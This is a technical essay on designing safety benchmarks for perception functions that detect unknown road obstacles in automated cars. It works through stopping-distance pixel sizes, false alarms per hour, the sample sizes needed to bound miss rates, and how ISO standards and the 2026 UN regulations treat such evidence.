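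However, the speed and the accuracy were measured in different settings. The AP of 87.5% on the road area of LostAndFound was measured on images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, which DINOv2 divides into about 10,700 patches. An image 640 pixels wide has only about 1,000 patches. At that size, a box 40 pixels wide in the full image shrinks to about 12 pixels, less than the width of one patch.

De Martino and colleagues measured accuracy at several image widths on railway images with artificial obstacles. The AP of the DINOv2 version fell from 46.8% at 896 pixels to 39.5% at 640. The AP of a version with DINOv3, which has larger patches, fell from 56.8% at 1792 pixels to 10.6% at 640. At 896 pixels, the DINOv2 version still processes 35 images per second on the embedded computer, but the paper gives no accuracy for road obstacles at that width.

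## What a benchmark for driving perception functions would need

The benchmarks described so far score models, but a car uses models as parts of perception functions. A perception function is a component with a stated task inside an operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the driving system). The task must be more specific than "detect unknown objects". For example, a usable task would be to report every obstacle at least 20 cm high in the car's own lane early enough for the car to stop, when driving on motorways by day at up to 100 km/h.

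The same OOD score can serve two functions with such different needs that no single ranking of detectors suits both. Shoeb and colleagues suggest using unknown-object detection to pick unusual objects out of recorded data, which would help developers understand the domain better. That function can take several seconds per image, and a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time. The obstacle function has a fraction of a second, and its false alarms can make a car brake hard in front of a lorry.

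### What the standards and UN rules require

No public benchmark seems to have an official role in the safety rules for driving perception functions. The rules require manufacturers to argue that their functions are safe and leave the choice of tests mostly to them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A typical case is a network that labels a mattress "road" while the camera, computer and code all work as designed. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers must make the known hazardous situations safe enough and show that the unknown ones are rare enough, using acceptance criteria they set themselves.

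ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, deals mainly with machine learning. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. Its table of contents lists clauses on metrics and thresholds, the safety analysis of datasets, virtual and physical testing, and data collection after release. No clause heading names a benchmark, and the document is unlikely to require a leaderboard score because its stated scope excludes the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

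In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) apply ISO/PAS 8800 to perception datasets. They analyse which hazards can result from gaps in a dataset and explain how to derive safety requirements for it. Earlier, partners in the German research project KI Absicherung looked for measurable evidence about specific weaknesses of neural networks for pedestrian detection, so that manufacturers could use this evidence in a safety argument.

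The United Nations rules on automated driving are newer. The responsible UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected them to take effect about a month later. But the formal notice on the vehicle approval regulation (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

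Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they do this with a safety case, a document of claims, arguments and evidence, and that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) say the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A Dutch proposal for a UN session in late October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also avoid AI test procedures for individual products.

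A benchmark result can still be one piece of evidence in a safety case if the manufacturer can explain what it implies for the perception function. The requirements below are inferences about what would make that explanation possible. Their numbers are calculated from assumed values using basic physics and statistics, not taken from a standard.

### Small objects at stopping distance

A car at speed $v$ with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs the distance

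$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. An object of width $w$ at that distance appears $fw/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. It is about 2,260 for Cityscapes. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a cube with sides of 20 cm.

| Speed and road | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Width of the cube | Area of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 8 m/s² | 19 m | 24 pixels | 566 pixels |
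| 100 km/h, dry | 8 m/s² | 62 m | 7.3 pixels | 53 pixels |
| 100 km/h, wet | 5 m/s² | 91 m | 5.0 pixels | 25 pixels |
| 130 km/h, dry | 8 m/s² | 100 m | 4.5 pixels | 21 pixels |

A camera with half the focal length captures twice as much of the scene to each side, but an object at the same distance covers only a quarter as many pixels. Detection distances therefore apply only to the camera used to measure them, and a manufacturer with a different camera can't simply adopt them from a benchmark.

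Most existing test objects appear much larger in the image than the cube. LostAndFound used the same camera setup as Cityscapes, and Chan and colleagues report that the average obstacle in its test set covers 0.08% of the image, or about 1,700 pixels. That is some thirty times the area of the cube at 62 m. A few very large objects raise this average, so the set also contains smaller ones, but an overall score is a poor measure of how well a method detects them. The default clean-up in SegmentMeIfYouCan would delete a perfect detection of the cube at 100 m, because it drops regions of fewer than 50 pixels. STU only scores up to 50 m, which under the same assumptions is enough for a speed of about 88 km/h.

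A benchmark for this function would have to record the distance to every object. Its main result could then be the distance from which the detector flags an object and keeps flagging it, compared with the car's stopping distance.

### False alarms per hour

At 10 frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If only 0.1% of them contain a false alarm, that is 36 frames an hour. Even if these come in groups of three consecutive frames, the car might brake unnecessarily 12 times an hour.

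The usual pixel metrics do not determine how many images contain a false alarm. At the threshold where RbA detects 95% of obstacle pixels, its false-positive rate (FPR95) on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan is 0.08%. The benchmark scores about 810,000 pixels per image there, so RbA wrongly flags an average of roughly 650 pixels per image. That average could come from thirteen 50-pixel specks in every image or from one 6,500-pixel region in every tenth image, so the share of images with a false alarm could be 100% or 10%.

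A benchmark needs hours of ordinary driving to count false alarms per hour, but the test sets contain very little because their designers looked for scenes with objects. All the DriveOSS recordings together last about 21 minutes at 10 frames per second.

If false alarms occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of having none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. A detector that raises no false alarms in 21 minutes could therefore still average eight or nine an hour. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 hours takes 300 hours without a false alarm, or 10.8 million frames at 10 frames per second.

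This is less expensive than it sounds, because nobody has to label the frames and reviewers only need to check the moments when the detector raised an alarm. The drives have to include whatever tends to fool a detector within the stated domain, such as hard shadows, patched asphalt, manhole covers and wet leaves. Three hundred hours on one clean motorway would prove little about how the detector performs on other motorways.

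### How many objects are enough?

Suppose a perception function may miss at most 1% of obstacles. A function that misses exactly 1% would detect $n$ independent obstacles in a row with probability $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So a test with 299 obstacles and no misses shows a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the function misses one obstacle, the test needs 473 obstacles to show the same. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence requires 2,995 obstacles and no misses.

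The 388 labelled regions in RoadObstacle21 may not be enough, because they come from only 8 scenes. Obstacles in the same scene share the road surface, the light and the camera position, so a detector that fails on one because the sun reflects off the wet road will probably fail on others in that scene too.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such groups. With $n$ objects, an average of $m$ per scene, and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two objects in the same scene, the test is worth about

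$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent objects. No published value of $\rho$ seems to exist for these datasets, so the table assumes a modest 0.1. The last column gives the highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect result.

| Dataset | Labelled regions | Scenes | Equivalent independent objects | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 388 | 8 | 67 | 4.3% |
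| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,709 | 12 | 113 | 2.6% |
| LiDAR guided Small Obstacle | 1,203 | 2 | 20 | 14% |

The number of labelled regions is misleading, most clearly in the third dataset, which was recorded in India. It has three times as many regions as RoadObstacle21, but they show six types of object in two scenes. Chan and colleagues point out that this dataset and LostAndFound are large because their frames were sampled densely from video. Twenty frames filmed from a car approaching one crate contain twenty labelled regions, but they are close to a single trial. It makes more sense to count encounters, where an encounter is one object in one place under one set of conditions, however many frames it lasts.

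The benchmark should record all of a car's sensors during the same encounters, because separate tests can't show how often the sensors miss the same obstacle. A 1% limit on the camera's miss rate may be stricter than necessary, since many cars have a second sensor, but that depends on how much their misses overlap. If the camera misses 1% of obstacles, a lidar misses 5%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.05%. If the lidar also misses half of the objects that the camera missed, perhaps because they are small and distant, the combined rate is 0.5%, ten times as high.

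### Labels, thresholds and results by condition

The test scenes need labels for both known classes and unknown objects. For the obstacle function, a broken-down car or a person lying in the lane matters as much as a mattress. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21, however, all fall outside the Cityscapes classes. ISSU and DriveOSS have both kinds of label in the same scenes, but neither restricts its scores to the car's own lane.

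Complete labels are expensive. Shoeb and colleagues suggest letting a strong segmentation network label the known classes, but warn that this favours methods built on the same network. In DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues used the Mask4Former network to draft the known-class labels. Annotators then corrected the draft by hand, and at least one other person checked each sequence. Any errors they missed would still favour Mask4Former-3D, one of the methods tested, so a small bias may remain.

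Developers should have to submit a fixed threshold with their program, because a car can't tune its threshold on the streets it is about to drive. If the function waits for several consecutive alarms before it reacts, they should have to submit that rule too, because it changes the number of false alarms and the detection distance.

A benchmark for a function with a stated domain would need to report results for each part of that domain, because a detector could find every obstacle in sunshine and most obstacles overall while failing in rain. Yan and colleagues sort the unknown objects in DriveOSS into six categories (containers, furniture, tools, personal belongings, service equipment such as shopping carts, and roadside debris) and record them in five conditions, which makes 30 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each combination would take 8,970 independent encounters in total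 without a miss, but the test set has 16 sequences.

A benchmark could accept a looser limit for each combination. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 encounters without a miss, which reduces the total to 1,770. The benchmark could also leave out conditions in which the car won't drive itself. A function restricted to dry motorways by day doesn't need a test in snow, provided that the car reliably detects when it starts to snow.

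### Test data that developers cannot tune to

Hiding the labels does not stop a team from passing such a test by luck if it can submit many times. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 1%, to a test that requires detecting 299 obstacles without a miss. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. Versions from one team tend to miss the same objects, so the real figure would be lower, but the team's best result would still overstate how well the detector performs.

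Organisers can limit the number of submissions, run the programs themselves on hidden images, as the Fishyscapes team did, and replace the objects regularly. Replacing the objects is the hardest of these to sustain. Even the Fishyscapes team fell behind its renewal schedule, and photographing new objects on real roads would cost much more than pasting in images from the web.

Participants should also declare everything that went into the detector, including pretraining data, text prompts and any objects used as stand-ins for unknown ones. Organisers can then report results separately for objects that resemble the declared stand-ins and for those that do not. A large gap would be a warning that the detector may not generalise beyond objects like its stand-ins.

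### Speed and accuracy on the same hardware

A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m during every 100 milliseconds of computing time. A benchmark should therefore measure latency on hardware that fits in a car, with the same program and image size that produced the accuracy results.

The fast version of PixOOD by de Martino and colleagues processes images 640 pixels wide. In a Cityscapes image reduced to that width, the 20 cm cube at 62 m fills less than 3% of one DINOv2 patch, compared with about 27% at full resolution. At this image size, the program may run well within the time limit but have almost no chance of detecting the cube.

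The hardware can also change the output. When de Martino and colleagues compiled DINOv2 in half precision for the embedded computer, one of its standard operations became numerically unstable, and its output barely resembled the original. The same operation worked on a desktop graphics card, so a developer who checked accuracy only there would have missed the fault. The researchers replaced the operation before measuring.

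Methods also tend to run faster in laboratory tests than they would in a car. In these tests, the embedded computer ran in its highest power mode. In a car, other networks may need the same processor. Shoeb and colleagues list compatibility with multi-task networks as an open problem. The processing times of the slowest frames matter more than the average, because an obstacle can appear in any of those frames.

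### Weighting mistakes by their consequences

A late detection can be nearly as bad as a miss. If a car at 100 km/h first detects an object at distance $d$ and brakes as hard as in the earlier example, it hits the object at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - vt)}.$$

| Distance at first detection | Impact speed | Share of the car's energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 0 km/h | 0% |
| 50 m | 50 km/h | 25% |
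| 40 m | 68 km/h | 46% |
| 30 m | 82 km/h | 67% |
| 14 m or less | 100 km/h | 100% |

A car that detects the object 12 m too late hits it at 50 km/h. The last column could serve as a simple safety-weighted score, averaged over all encounters, where 0 means the warning came in time and 1 means it made no difference.

Pixel metrics instead give the most weight to the end of the approach, because an object covers more pixels the closer it gets. If a car records an object at constant speed from 100 m down to 10 m, about 93% of the object's pixels come from frames taken less than 62 m away. A detector could miss the object in every earlier frame, when a warning would have let the car stop, and still find 93% of its pixels by detecting it perfectly afterwards. FPR95, which requires 95%, would barely reflect the failure.

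The energy score is crude in other ways. It scores a cardboard box the same as a concrete block and ignores the possibility of steering around either. Shoeb and colleagues note that an animal on the road calls for a different response than lost cargo does, and that a billboard beside the road is less urgent than a moving pedestrian in an unfamiliar outfit. A more detailed score would need weights for mass, movement and position. People would disagree about those weights, so a benchmark should also publish the unweighted distances.

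The benchmark would also need to weight false alarms by duration and location, because one that persists in the lane can cause a rear-end collision, while one that lasts a single frame on the hard shoulder is harmless.

### What the car does with the warning

ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the behaviour of the vehicle, so evidence about the detector alone is incomplete. A benchmark can get closer to measuring that behaviour by running the same planning software on the detector's output and on the true labels, then comparing the two planned paths. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a metric of this kind in 2020 for ordinary object detectors. Such a metric heavily penalises a falsely detected crate in the lane, but gives no penalty for one beside the road that leaves the plan unchanged.

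The result depends on the planner. A very cautious one may slow down near anything unusual and so hide the weaknesses of a poor detector, and a manufacturer's own planner may respond quite differently from the one in the benchmark. With recorded images, the next frame shows the scene from the original car's position even if the planner brakes, so testing the whole sequence of detecting, braking and detecting again requires a simulator or a test track.

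Shoeb and colleagues find little research on how unknown-object detection affects planning, so there is no established planning test for a benchmark to adopt. For now, detection distance and false alarms per hour are probably better headline results, because developers of any planner can use them. A planning test could supplement them.

### Staging, simulation and objects nobody thought of

Leaving a 20 cm cube in a live motorway lane for a test would be unsafe. The STU team placed its objects on quiet roads, and Shoeb and colleagues say that safety requirements like this make street scenes in benchmarks simpler than real traffic. Tests on a closed track can run at full speed, but the encounters with objects share a few backgrounds, so they count as fewer independent trials.

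Waiting for hazards to occur naturally is slow for a research team. If a test car met one suitable object every 1,000 km, which is only a guess, it would have to drive about 300,000 km to find 299. A manufacturer with 1,000 customer cars that each drive 50 km a day would cover that distance in six days. Its recordings would be biased, though, if the cars saved only scenes in which their own detectors had detected something. Also saving every scene in which the driver braked or swerved sharply would capture some of the scenes the detectors missed.

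Simulation avoids the danger and can repeat an encounter at any distance and in any light. The UN rules allow it alongside track and road tests, but manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Yan and colleagues argue that objects inserted into real lidar scans cannot fully reproduce how materials reflect the laser or how objects hide one another. The BRAVO results give some support to comparing methods on artificial objects, but they don't show that a miss rate measured in simulation holds on the road.

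Rebuilding a few hundred staged encounters in the simulator would directly test whether its results match the real ones. If the detector misses 4% of the real objects but only 1% of their copies, the simulator makes the task too easy, and its miss rates are not safe to use unadjusted. Where the real and simulated results agree, simulation can cover distances and lighting conditions that would be too expensive to stage.

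Choosing the test objects is a harder problem, because no list of unknown objects is complete. The calculation with 299 obstacles only holds for objects drawn from the same population as those in the test. If 2% of the obstacles on real roads are of kinds that the test leaves out, and the detector misses all of them, its true miss rate is at least 2%, even if it detects every obstacle in the test. Defining the task by size and position, as in "every obstacle at least 20 cm high in the lane", covers kinds that nobody has named. But the organisers still have to choose actual objects, and they will tend to choose ones that are easy to buy and carry.

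The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next object on the road will be of a kind not yet recorded. It is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a random sample, divided by the total number of objects in the sample. If a fleet has recorded 500 obstacles and 40 kinds occur only once, about 8% of future obstacles will be of a new kind. The figure depends on how finely people divide objects into kinds, and a new kind is not always hard to detect, but 8% is too large to ignore when the target is a miss rate of 1%.

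Manufacturers will have to collect some of this information anyway. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the UN rules require monitoring and reporting after a system goes on sale. ISO includes clauses on field data, retraining and renewed approval. If manufacturers shared the obstacles they found, organisers could add them to the next edition of the test. With each edition, they could also publish an estimate of the share of obstacle kinds the test is missing.
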